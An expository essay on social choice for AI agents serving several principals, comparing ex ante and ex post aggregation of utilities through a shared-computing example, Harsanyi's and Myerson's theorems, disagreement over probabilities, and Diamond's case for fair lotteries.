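# Should an AI serving competing objectives aggregate them before or after chance is resolved?

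## Two principals, a lottery and two ways to score it

An AI agent that acts for several people, or that pursues several goals for one person, has to turn several scores into one before it can choose. When its options have uncertain results, it can do this in two orders. It can calculate each side's expected score from an option and then combine those expectations, which economists call *ex ante* aggregation. Or it can combine the sides' scores within each possible final outcome and then average over the outcomes, which they call *ex post* aggregation. The two orders often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones, most visibly when the agent can satisfy only one of two people and could toss a coin to decide which.

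Economists studied this problem decades before anyone built such agents. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) pointed out that a formula for social welfare may not settle a collective decision until someone also specifies whether to measure people's utilities before or after the uncertainty resolves. He saw the same question behind the debate over whether to judge a society by the incomes people end up with or by the opportunities they had.

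The question is now a practical one for AI. Alignment is the project of making AI systems act as people intend, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes, critically, that applied alignment methods typically aggregate preferences across many individuals. Often nobody has chosen the aggregation rule. Developers commonly train a language model against a single reward score fitted to many people's ratings of its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the raters really disagree, fitting that score already amounts to aggregating their preferences.

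### One hour of computing time

Suppose two researchers share an AI agent that schedules their jobs. Each researcher is a *principal*, a person on whose behalf the agent acts. Tonight one hour on a fast machine is free. Each principal has a job that needs the whole hour, so the agent cannot split it. It has five options:

- A: give the hour to principal 1.
- B: give the hour to principal 2.
- F: toss a fair coin between A and B.
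- S: pass up the fast machine and run shortened versions of both jobs on a slow one.
- J: send both jobs to an outside cluster, which has room for both but is as likely as not to be down tonight, in which case neither job runs.

To compare these, the agent needs a *utility* for each principal, a number for how good an outcome is for that principal, on a scale that reflects the principal's preferences between gambles. A full run has utility 1 and no run has utility 0. A shortened run has utility 0.4 for each principal here, which means the principal is indifferent between it and a 40 per cent chance of a full run. The probability-weighted average of these utilities ranks gambles as the principal does, so each principal prefers an even chance of a full run (0.5) to a certain shortened run (0.4).

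F and J are *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A, B and S are also lotteries, each with a single certain outcome. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and a *mixed policy* leaves some of its choices to a random draw. An agent that tosses a coin whenever the two principals want the same hour follows a mixed policy.

The last ingredient is a *welfare function*, W, which turns the principals' utilities into one overall score. The sum is the most familiar choice. The product and the minimum (the utility of whoever does worst) both give more weight to the side that has less. Writing E for the expectation, the average of a quantity with each value weighted by its probability, the two orders are:

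- Ex ante: W(E[u1], E[u2])
- Ex post: E[W(u1, u2)]

"Before" and "after" refer to the standpoint from which the principals are compared, not to where the averaging sits in the formula. Ex ante aggregation compares the principals' prospects, so it takes each principal's expectation first and then applies W. Ex post aggregation compares how the principals fare in finished outcomes, so it applies W within each outcome and then averages the results. The agent can compute both before it acts. Some of the literature on fair division also uses "ex post" for a stricter requirement, that every possible outcome must meet some standard. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, distinguish that requirement from the averaged version, which is the one meant here.

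The ex ante formula is already in use. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which covers training one policy on feedback from several parties, takes the policy's expected value to each party and then applies a welfare function to those values. The function may be utilitarian, based on the worst-off party, or product-based.

### The scores

When W is the minimum, the ex ante score is the smaller of the two principals' expected utilities, and the ex post score is the average of the minimum utility in each outcome. In the coin toss, F, each principal has an even chance of utility 1, so both expected utilities are 0.5 and the ex ante score is 0.5. Heads gives (1, 0) and tails gives (0, 1), both with minimum 0, so the ex post score is 0. The outside cluster, J, has the same expected utilities and so the same ex ante score. Its outcomes are (1, 1), with minimum 1, and (0, 0), with minimum 0,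 so its ex post score is 0.5.

| Option | Possible utilities | Expected utilities | Minimum, ex ante | Minimum, ex post | Sum, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| S | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| J | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the sum, the order makes no difference, since S scores 0.8 and everything else scores 1 either way. With the minimum, the order changes what the agent does. If the outside cluster withdraws its offer, so that J is no longer available, an agent that scores ex ante tosses the coin, while one that scores ex post runs the two shortened jobs and rates the coin toss no higher than giving the hour to principal 1 outright.

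Each order leaves something out. Ex ante scoring gives F and J the same number, although under J the principals win or lose together and under F one wins exactly when the other loses. Expected utilities carry no trace of whether two people's fortunes rise and fall together. Ex post scoring gives F and A the same number, although principal 2 had an even chance under F and none under A. Once the coin has come down for principal 1, the outcome is (1, 0) in both cases, and the formula has no place for the chance that principal 2 had. (Peter Diamond's objection of 1967, the best-known argument for fair lotteries, starts from this second omission.)

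In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) illustrate both omissions with three options that match J, F and A, except that the outcomes are incomes rather than the utilities used in the computing case. They took the options from *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, in which Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler argued that one must deal with inequality and uncertainty simultaneously.

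### Why a curved W makes the order matter

A weighted sum is linear, so an extra tenth of utility for principal 1 adds the same amount to the score whatever principal 2 has. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so aggregating before or after averaging gives the same score. The minimum is not linear, because an extra tenth for principal 1 adds a tenth to the score if principal 1 is behind and nothing if principal 1 is ahead. Averaging first combines an outcome in which principal 1 is far ahead with one in which principal 2 is, so W is applied to two equal numbers and the inequality within each outcome doesn't affect the score. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, if W is *concave* (it never curves upwards), the ex ante score is never lower than the ex post score. The two scores are equal for J because the principals have equal utility in each of its outcomes, and the minimum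 is linear across such outcomes.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen give an example that compares the coin toss with the compromise. Two people live two units apart, and each person's cost is their distance from a facility that has to be placed. If a fair coin decides which home gets the facility, each person has an expected cost of 1, so the larger expected cost is 1. But one person always ends up at distance 2, so the expected value of the larger cost is 2. Building at the midpoint gives each person a cost of 1 for certain. The coin toss and the midpoint therefore tie when judged ex ante, but the coin toss is twice as bad when judged ex post.

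The product scores J at 0.25 ex ante and 0.5 ex post, and F at 0.25 and 0. A concave W could not score J higher ex post than ex ante. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) explains the pattern by showing that, for the product, the two orders agree whenever the principals' utilities are statistically independent. If each principal gets a separate coin toss, as when each of two machines may or may not be free, the product scores 0.25 either way. So the order changes the product's score only when the principals' utilities are correlated. With the minimum, the order matters even when the utilities are independent, since two separate coins score 0.5 ex ante and 0.25 ex post.

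### When everyone expects to gain

Ex post scoring with a bent W can favor a lottery that every principal expects to be worse, which many people find hard to accept. Each principal expects 0.5 from the coin toss (F) and 0.4 from the shortened runs (S), so both would ask for the coin toss, but ex post scoring with the minimum ranks S above F. This violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that if every principal expects to do better under one lottery than under another, the first is better overall. The ex ante formula satisfies this principle as long as W goes up when everybody's number goes up.

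Rules less extreme than the minimum have the same problem. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato take W as the sum of the square roots of two people's utilities. In their first option, a fair coin decides which person gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81. In the second, the coin decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first option and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. Yet the first option always scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the second always scores 5 + 8 = 13, so ex post scoring ranks the second higher.

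An agent that uses ex ante scoring agrees with the principals in ranking F above S. But it knows in advance that, however the coin lands, its own welfare function will score the outcome at 0, when S would have given it 0.4 for certain. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that, on fairly standard assumptions, only a weighted sum avoids both this problem and going against a preference the principals share.

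### A common scale

All these numbers depend on the assumption that a unit of utility measures the same thing for both principals, which the principals' own choices don't guarantee. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that if an AI agent maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, doubling one person's reward function may change the agent's policy, even though that person's own best policy stays the same. In the computing case, doubling principal 1's utilities raises the summed score of A to 2, ahead of F and J at 1.5, S at 1.2 and B at 1, so an agent that was indifferent among four options now always gives the hour to principal 1.

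Which comparisons the agent needs depends on W. If we add 1 to all of principal 1's utilities instead of doubling them, the sum ranks the options as before. The minimum ranks them differently, because B now gives (1, 1) and beats every other option in either order. Mongin and Pivato credit Amartya Sen with the point that a sum requires only comparable *differences* in utility, while the minimum requires comparable *levels*, a much stronger requirement.

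Preference data may not supply even that much. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) ranks an AI's responses the same way for every set of reward functions that fits the data. This result limits what the data can support but leaves open whether the sum is fair. Using the minimum requires a comparison of reward levels from another source.

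One common convention, which the computing case follows, sets each principal's worst available result at 0 and best at 1. This gives the same range to a principal who stands to lose a month's work and one who would merely be annoyed. Economists who study the two orders often avoid this problem by assumption. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explicitly takes utilities to be fully measurable and comparable between people.

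### Where the chance comes from

The two formulas contain probabilities but don't specify where they come from. Several arguments for one order over the other depend on that origin, so we need to distinguish three sources.

Some chance comes from the environment. The agent does not control whether the outside cluster is down tonight and can only take the risk or decline it. Other chance comes from the agent's own random draw, as in F, where the agent decides whether to toss a coin and could toss again or ignore the result. If a power cut were equally likely to stop either principal's job, the utilities and probabilities would be the same as in F, and therefore so would both scores, but nobody would have chosen to randomize.

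The third source is difference of belief. Suppose each principal is 80 per cent sure that the coin will land in their own favour. Each then expects 0.8 from F, so the ex ante minimum, based on their own beliefs, is 0.8. No single set of odds could produce that figure, because only one of them can get the hour and their true chances add up to 1. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, retell a harsher example, in which Amy and Bob both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Under ex ante Pareto, the duel counts as an improvement. Economists call chance "risk" when everyone shares the same odds and "uncertainty" when the odds may differ from person to person. Fleurbaey avoids the difficulty by having the evaluator use its own probabilities throughout.

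### Two people or two goals

The utilities u1 and u2 need not belong to different people. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) consider agents that have several *objectives*, such as a traffic controller that should both cut delays and let more vehicles through. They apply a scalarisation function, which plays the role of W, to expected returns, so they follow the ex ante order. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) distinguish their problem from this one. In their main example, an agent runs a hotel for Alice and Bob, who earn the same money from it but differ in patience. If the agent served only Alice, it would expand the hotel at once, and if it served only Bob, it would never expand. The largest total comes from waiting two years.

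The algebra is the same in both settings, but not all the arguments carry over. Principal 2 can object to never having had a chance at the hour. When u1 and u2 are two goals of one person, nobody has that complaint, so it is much less troubling for ex post scoring to rate F and A alike. That person can also say how good each complete outcome is, delays and throughput together, and which gambles over such outcomes are worth taking. Two principals have no such shared judge. The two settings can overlap, though. Roijers and colleagues mention designers who are really a committee or a legislature, whose members have different preferences and agendas, so a weight between two goals may also be a weight between two groups of people.

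## Harsanyi's theorem and principals who disagree about the odds

The economist John Harsanyi based his case for the weighted sum on the assumption that everybody agrees on the probabilities. People who share an agent often disagree about them, and then the order of aggregation matters even for a plain sum.

### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has four premises:

- Each principal's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
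- The agent's preferences satisfy them too.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- The agent respects ex ante Pareto, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the principals are.

Anyone who satisfies the expected-utility axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function. The most disputed axiom is *independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. From these premises it follows that the agent's own utility, V, is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities plus a constant:

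V = a1·u1 + a2·u2 + b

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) sets out how much of Harsanyi's result depends on the version of the Pareto condition used. Pareto indifference alone yields a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative. If the agent must also favour any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, it can give every principal a positive weight.

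The computing case shows how the proof works. Let V be 0 for the outcome in which neither job runs. Let a1 be the agent's value for A, in which only principal 1's job runs, and a2 its value for B. The agent maximises expected utility, so the coin toss (F) is worth half of a1 plus half of a2. The outside cluster (J) runs both jobs or neither, so it is worth half of V(1, 1). Each principal expects 0.5 from F and 0.5 from J, so both are indifferent, and the agent must be indifferent too. Therefore V(1, 1) = a1 + a2. The agent can't add a bonus for equal treatment, because the principals are indifferent between J, which always treats them equally, and F, which never does.

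The general proof has the same two steps. First, by the Pareto premise, the agent's value for a lottery depends only on the pair of expected utilities that the lottery gives the principals. Second, mixing two lotteries averages both the principals' expected utilities and the agent's value, so the function from pairs to values must take an average of pairs to the same average of their values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this, and with a weighted sum the order of aggregation doesn't matter.

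We can now say which premise each use of the minimum breaks. Ex post scoring keeps the expected-utility axioms and breaks Pareto. Ex ante scoring keeps Pareto and breaks independence: the agent is indifferent between A and B, yet it prefers an even mixture of A and B to an "even mixture" of A and A. (Defenders of fair lotteries accept this and reject independence.)

An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have such an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay warns that adding a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function risks a choice that everyone opposes. It also connects the two forms of Pareto by showing that if everyone is indifferent between X and Y, the AI must be too.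 Adding to Y a tiny chance of an improvement that everyone wants makes everyone prefer the improved Y to X, so the AI must prefer it as well. Since this holds however tiny the chance, the AI can't rank X above the original Y. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that it can't rank Y above X.

### What remains open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show how much can depend on them with an example from the economist David Pearce. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the agent scales each child's utility from 0 to 1 over these two options alone, the first wins by 4 to 1. If it scales over everything that could conceivably happen, including the death of any one of the other four, an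 extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's utility and the cure wins. Peitler and Schlag derive both scalings from expected utility, Pareto and equal treatment, adding a different condition for each on the information the agent may use. An AI agent that rescaled its principals' utilities to the options currently available would choose the extra toys over the cure.

A longer-running dispute is about what the agent adds up. A principal who takes a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000 may care less about the second $500 than the first, or may just dislike risk. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent only choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up how much people gain. Hosoya compares the theorem with a parallel one by Charles Harvey, in which utility measures the size of improvements directly. If both theorems hold for the same society,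 under some technical conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for everyone. Nothing about the two concepts suggests that they should, so Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

*Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) relaxes the premise that each principal averages a single utility function. It considers people who judge a gamble by one point in its distribution, such as the median result or the worst in twenty. The Pareto principle can then force the agent to follow one person alone, and something like Harsanyi's sum returns only under a weaker version of the principle. A safety team that looks only at bad-case results judges gambles this way, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to expect that its preferences will combine in a simple sum with those of a team that looks at averages.

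*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) allows for principals who are unsure of their own tastes. Each has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if all the functions in the set agree. The ordinary Pareto condition therefore doesn't apply when principal 1 prefers B to A and principal 2 can't decide. The paper adds the condition that if no principal considers A at least as good as B, the agent shouldn't either. Suppose also that everyone clearly ranks some pair of outcomes the same way. Then, however one picks a utility function from each principal's set, the agent's own set must include some weighted sum of the picks. So an agent that doesn't know exactly what its principals want can't drop an inconvenient reading of their wishes, and it still uses a sum under every reading it keeps.

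### Deciding early or late

Harsanyi's theorem is about how an agent ranks lotteries. Myerson reached a similar conclusion in 1981 by comparing an agent's choices before and after uncertainty resolves.

Suppose the fast machine is equally likely to accept only principal 1's job or only principal 2's, and the slow machine is available either way. If an agent that maximises the minimum waits to learn which job the fast machine accepts, it will choose the shortened runs in both cases, which gives each principal 0.4. If it must commit beforehand, it will commit to running whichever job fits, because each principal then expects 0.5. This is Myerson's *timing effect*. An agent that maximises the sum runs the full job whether it decides before or after.

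Myerson's *linearity* condition rules out the effect by requiring that an early choice give each principal exactly the average of what the later choices would have given. His first theorem is that any rule satisfying linearity must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, if it also always picks a Pareto-optimal result (one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off).

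His *concavity* condition is weaker and requires only that no principal lose by early choice. He also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the agent wasn't going to choose doesn't change its choice. Together with Pareto optimality, these conditions leave two kinds of rule, the utilitarian and the egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the same utility, on a suitable scale, and makes that utility as high as possible. Such a rule is concave because the agent can plan in advance to do whatever it would have done after waiting. If waiting would give both principals 0.4 in one of two equally likely cases and 0.6 in the other, that plan gives both an expected 0.5, so the early choice gives both at least 0.5.

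Maximising the product of the principals' payoffs fails the test. Suppose that on half of all nights the agent has two hours to divide, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, and on the other half someone else has already fixed the payoffs at 3 for principal 1 and 1 for principal 2. An agent that maximises the product night by night splits the two hours evenly, so the principals average 2 and 1. If it plans ahead and maximises the product of their averages, it gives both hours to principal 2, and they average 1.5 each. Principal 1 therefore wants the agent to wait until it knows which kind of night it is, while principal 2 wants it to commit beforehand. They disagree in the same way if the agent maximises the smaller payoff, because it can't take away principal 1's surplus. Myerson's egalitarian rules avoid this disagreement only because he assumes that the agent can always discard a surplus.

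Myerson wrote that under a concave rule "timing would never be a cause for dispute", since everyone would want the decision made early. He illustrated this with a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which both people prefer to a certain (4, 4). Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result of that toss equitable. Prettenthaler's subject is disaster relief, which is meant to help whoever is worst off after a flood rather than whoever had the worst prospects before it. Gajdos and Maurin proved that several reasonable assumptions rule out judging purely by expectations. So a unanimous preference for an early decision may not settle how to judge the outcome.

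### When the principals' forecasts differ

So far, both principals have put the same odds on every event. Now suppose that principal 1 gives rain tomorrow a 90 per cent chance and principal 2 gives it 10 per cent. The agent could let the weather decide who gets the hour, with principal 1 getting it if it rains and principal 2 if it stays dry. Each principal then expects 0.9, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss. But exactly one of them will get the hour, so the expected sum is 1 whatever the agent's own forecast, the same as for F. An agent that weights the principals equally is therefore indifferent between the two options, even though both principals strongly prefer to let the weather decide.

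Mongin and Pivato set out the general result. Suppose the agent and two principals each have one set of probabilities and one utility function, and the principals agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. If the principals' utilities differ, the agent can respect ex ante Pareto only if their probabilities are identical. The agent values each state of the world at one probability times one utility. The weighted sum of the principals' valuations adds two such products for each state, each with its own probability and utility, and in general no single product can match that sum. Relaxing the expected-utility axioms does not help much. The conflict remains even if the agent satisfies only state dominance, the requirement that an option is better overall if its outcome is better in every state.

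Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep ex ante Pareto and derive what the agent must then do. They assume that the agent can mix policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex set. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations, where each expectation uses that principal's own probabilities. Each expectation is itself a sum over the things the agent might observe. For an observation *o*, such as rain, principal 1's share is the probability that principal 1 gave to *o*, times what principal 1 would expect after seeing it. So once the agent has observed *o*, it should maximise

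w1·P1(o)·E1[u1 | o] + w2·P2(o)·E2[u2 | o]

After an observation, the AI multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to it. If the weights start out equal and it rains, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. With the weights rescaled to 9 and 1, giving the hour to principal 1 scores 9, giving it to principal 2 scores 1, and the shortened runs score 4. A dry day would reverse the ratio. If the principals make the same independent forecasts for a second day and it rains again, the ratio reaches 81 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs on evidence, but it changes how much each principal's interests count. When the principals have the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays constant, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

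Equivalently, the agent acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided whose picture of the world is true, and as if only that person's utility counted in that world. It is then an unusual expected-utility maximiser, because its utility function depends on the state of the world. Mongin and Pivato discuss this way of avoiding the impossibility but think the drawback is too great, because the probabilities no longer represent anyone's beliefs.

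Critch and Russell use the example of dividing a cake. Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, and neither cares about the colour. If a robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights on their utilities can't offer them this. If the weights are close enough to equal, it always splits the cake, and if they are far enough apart, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Either way, at least one person expects less than 27.

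The result assumes that when the principals create the agent, they know its policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree after discussing them. Critch and Russell also point out that the principals must still be willing to honour the arrangement after the agent has settled their implicit bets. Principal 2, for example, has a strong motive to back out after a week of rain.

The principals' relative weights can change over time even when they agree about the odds. Bahmani and colleagues measure social welfare by adding up the principals' payoffs, each discounted at that principal's own rate. A patient principal discounts distant payoffs less than an impatient one does, so the further ahead the agent looks, the more the patient principal's interests count.

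### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob each expect 27 units of utility from the bet, but no single set of odds makes both of them right to prefer it to sharing. Giving one person the whole cake produces 30 units in total, while an even split produces 40, or 20 each. If the true chance of a red cake is p, the bet gives Alice an expected 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). Alice does better than 20 only if p is above two-thirds, and Bob only if p is below one-third. At even odds, the bet gives each of them an expected 15, so both would do better to share.

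Mongin (2015) named this pattern in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. Unanimity is *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor country with an old way of life and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the inhabitants favour the bridge because they want the old ways swept aside and expect it to do that. The rest favour it because they want a little convenience and expect the old ways to survive. Each group would oppose the bridge if it shared the other's forecast. Mongin argues that a bare preference isn't a reason for anything, so an observer who decides on the people's behalf has to rely on their reasons, which conflict here.

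As Mongin says, this doesn't make the bridge a bad idea. Mongin and Pivato give a case in which two people each expect 8 from a gamble and 0 from the alternative. In one state of the world, the gamble gives the first person 20 and the second −10, and in the other state these payoffs are swapped. Each thinks the state in which they gain is likelier, so their unanimity is spurious. But the total is 10 either way, so an observer who adds utilities would accept the gamble without deciding whose odds are right. The cake bet, by contrast, lowers the total whichever bettor is right.

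The duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) is a harsher case of the same kind. Each duellist gets utility 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, each duellist's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both want to fight, though the duel is certain to lower the sum of their utilities by 4.

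Such cases don't require wild overconfidence. Mongin shows that in the standard model, two people agree spuriously on infinitely many gambles if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) studies people who consider many probability distributions, some more plausible than others. Ex ante Pareto then requires the agent to give somebody zero weight unless there is one distribution that everybody considers most plausible, even if their views are otherwise very close. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces the difficulty to spurious agreement, and its proof constructs a pair of options on which the individuals agree in this way.

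Gilboa and his co-authors respond by restricting the Pareto condition, so that the agent has to follow the principals' shared preference only between lotteries for which they all agree on the probability of each outcome. The restricted condition covers the coin toss but not the duel, the cake bet or the weather bet. They prove that an agent satisfies it exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the principals' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50 per cent and value the bet at 30 and the split at 40, so it would cut the cake in half.

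Averaging beliefs has its own problem, which Mongin and Pivato illustrate with three possible states. At first, both people give them probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. Then one learns privately that the third state is false, and the other learns privately that the first is false. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 4 per cent, and so does the average. But anyone who knew both facts would know that the middle state is true. Suppose both people must choose between a prize if either outer state is true and the same prize if the middle one is. They agree on the prize's value and on the odds, 96 to 4, so both wrongly choose the outer states, and the restricted condition would have the agent do the same.

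This problem arises only if the two haven't shared what they know. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's theorem that people can't disagree if they started from the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Critch and Russell's principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so they must have started from different probabilities. An agent should therefore have its principals pool what they know before it treats their disagreement as something to bet on. Critch and Russell name methods for sharing information as future work.

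### An agent that knows better

An AI agent may know more than either principal. Suppose both principals think that the outside cluster (J) has a 90 per cent chance of being up, but the agent has seen a status page that lowers the chance to 10 per cent. Each principal expects 0.9 from J and 0.4 from the shortened runs, so both prefer J. They agree on tastes and odds, so their unanimity is genuine, and even the restricted Pareto condition requires the agent to send both jobs to a cluster that is probably down. Under that condition, the agent's probability must be an average of the principals' probabilities, which here is 90 per cent, so the agent cannot use what it learned from the status page.

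Part of the trouble comes from asking the principals about tonight's options instead of about the agent's policy. Both would have chosen in advance a policy of checking the status page first. Critch and Russell apply Pareto to whole policies, so their agent checks the page and runs the shortened jobs. But it interprets the page using each principal's own model of the world. If principal 2 believes that status pages are worthless, the agent has to evaluate principal 2's prospects as if that were true. The agent can use data that its principals lack, but it has to interpret the data as each principal would, even if it understands them better.

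Economists of the *ex post school*, such as Peter Hammond, take the opposite view. They would have the agent combine the principals' utilities for finished outcomes with its own probabilities, and ignore unanimous preferences that rest on different probabilities. Mongin objects that the school doesn't explain where the agent's probabilities should come from, beyond the advice to use all relevant information. The approach also needs a clearer line between outcomes and gambles than there is. "Principal 1 gets the hour" looks like a finished outcome, but it is still a gamble if the job might crash. Mongin and Pivato report a case, constructed by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, in which an observer keeps switching between two options as the outcomes are described in finer detail.

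A reply in the discussion below the essay on CEV proposes keeping the Pareto condition but applying it to what the principals would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI does. They would then all have the same odds, so Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. But the agent might override a choice that all its principals agree on, based on forecasts they can't check. An agent that can talk to its principals would do better to tell them what it knows first, because if they change their minds, it won't have to override them.

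If the principals still disagree about the odds, letting them bet may persuade them to share a robot. Two principals who each expect 27 from a robot that bets may refuse to share one that offers them 20 each. Critch and Russell are concerned with larger stakes, such as two states that race to build separate AI systems because they can't agree on a policy for a joint one. How far this justifies a bet depends on how much the bet reduces the principals' total payoff. Letting the weather decide who gets the computing hour leaves the total at 1 whatever happens, as a coin toss does, although an agent that already expects rain would knowingly favour principal 1. The cake bet reduces the total by a quarter whatever the cake's colour, and the robot knows this before it looks.

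## Diamond's objection and the case for fair lotteries

An agent that follows Harsanyi's theorem and weights its principals equally doesn't care whether it tosses a coin for the computing hour (F) or gives the hour to principal 1 (A). In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that it should care. His objection applies even when everyone agrees about the odds.

### One kidney, two patients

In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal illustrates the problem with one kidney and two patients who would benefit equally from it. The utilities are the same as for A, B and F, so a planner who adds them up is again indifferent between choosing a patient and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss strictly better than choosing patient 1 outright, because it gives the other patient "a fair shake".

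To find the premise that he was attacking, we can set out who gets the kidney under each policy:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
| Choose patient 1 outright | Patient 1 | Patient 1 |

On heads, the two policies have the same result. On tails, they differ only in which patient gets the kidney, and by assumption neither result is better than the other. So each policy's outcome is at least as good as the other's however the coin lands, and by *state dominance* the policies are equally good. Independence implies the same conclusion, because the coin toss is an even mixture of two options that the planner ranks equally.

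Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject part of this argument. They could deny that it would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney, but that would change the example. They could reject state dominance, and independence with it. Or they could deny that "patient 1 gets the kidney" is a complete description of what happened. Diamond rejected state dominance, but only for society. He thought that individuals could reasonably care only about how things end up, but that "society is also interested in the process of choice".

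This counts against Diamond's view, because independence is very plausible in other cases. In one of Segal's examples, a game-show host tosses a coin. On tails you win whatever is in a locked box, and on heads a charity gives a million dollars to the schools of Northchester. In another version the money goes to Southchester instead. If you don't care which county gets the money, it seems you shouldn't care which version you play. Diamond has to explain why the kidney is different. His explanation must also apply only to groups, since he lets each patient's own preferences between gambles satisfy the axiom. Fairness could explain both why the kidney is different and why the exception applies only to groups. Who should get the kidney on tails may depend on who would have got it on heads, because the same two people have to share the chances.

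Even with a more egalitarian W, an agent that scores ex post still rates F and A alike. Fleurbaey, who defends ex post scoring, classifies Diamond as an "ex-ante egalitarian", someone who is averse to inequality in people's expected utilities.

### Harsanyi's reply

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), Harsanyi replied to Diamond that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the paper's subtitle. In Segal's summary, Harsanyi argued that a lottery doesn't create equality, because one patient still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. He also argued that it doesn't spare the planner a hard choice, because nothing forces the planner to follow the result of the coin toss.

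Harsanyi also argued that artificial lotteries are superfluous. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, report that he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Accidents of birth and personal history have already decided who is ill and who is talented. If a random draw made an allocation fairer, it might seem that we should use genetic engineering to reshuffle everybody's genes at random, but hardly anyone thinks that would be a moral improvement.

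Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but draw a different conclusion. Before anyone was born, nobody had a better claim than anyone else to a particular set of genes, and chance then decided who got which, so a second lottery would add nothing. On their view, an artificial lottery is no better than a natural one, but either can be better than having someone pick the winner. So if a power cut is equally likely to stop either principal's job, the agent has no reason to toss a coin as well.

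However, this reply depends on when the agent starts counting. Epstein and Segal's model takes the starting time and each person's weight at that time as given, so it can't determine whether last week's power cut already gave principal 2 a fair chance or whether tonight's hour is a fresh case.

Harsanyi advised people who find the sum too tolerant of inequality to reject his individualism axiom, which ties society's ranking to the individuals' preferences, and keep the axioms of rational choice. He warned that they would then often be putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. Diamond's followers mostly kept the Pareto principle instead and looked for a weaker substitute for independence.

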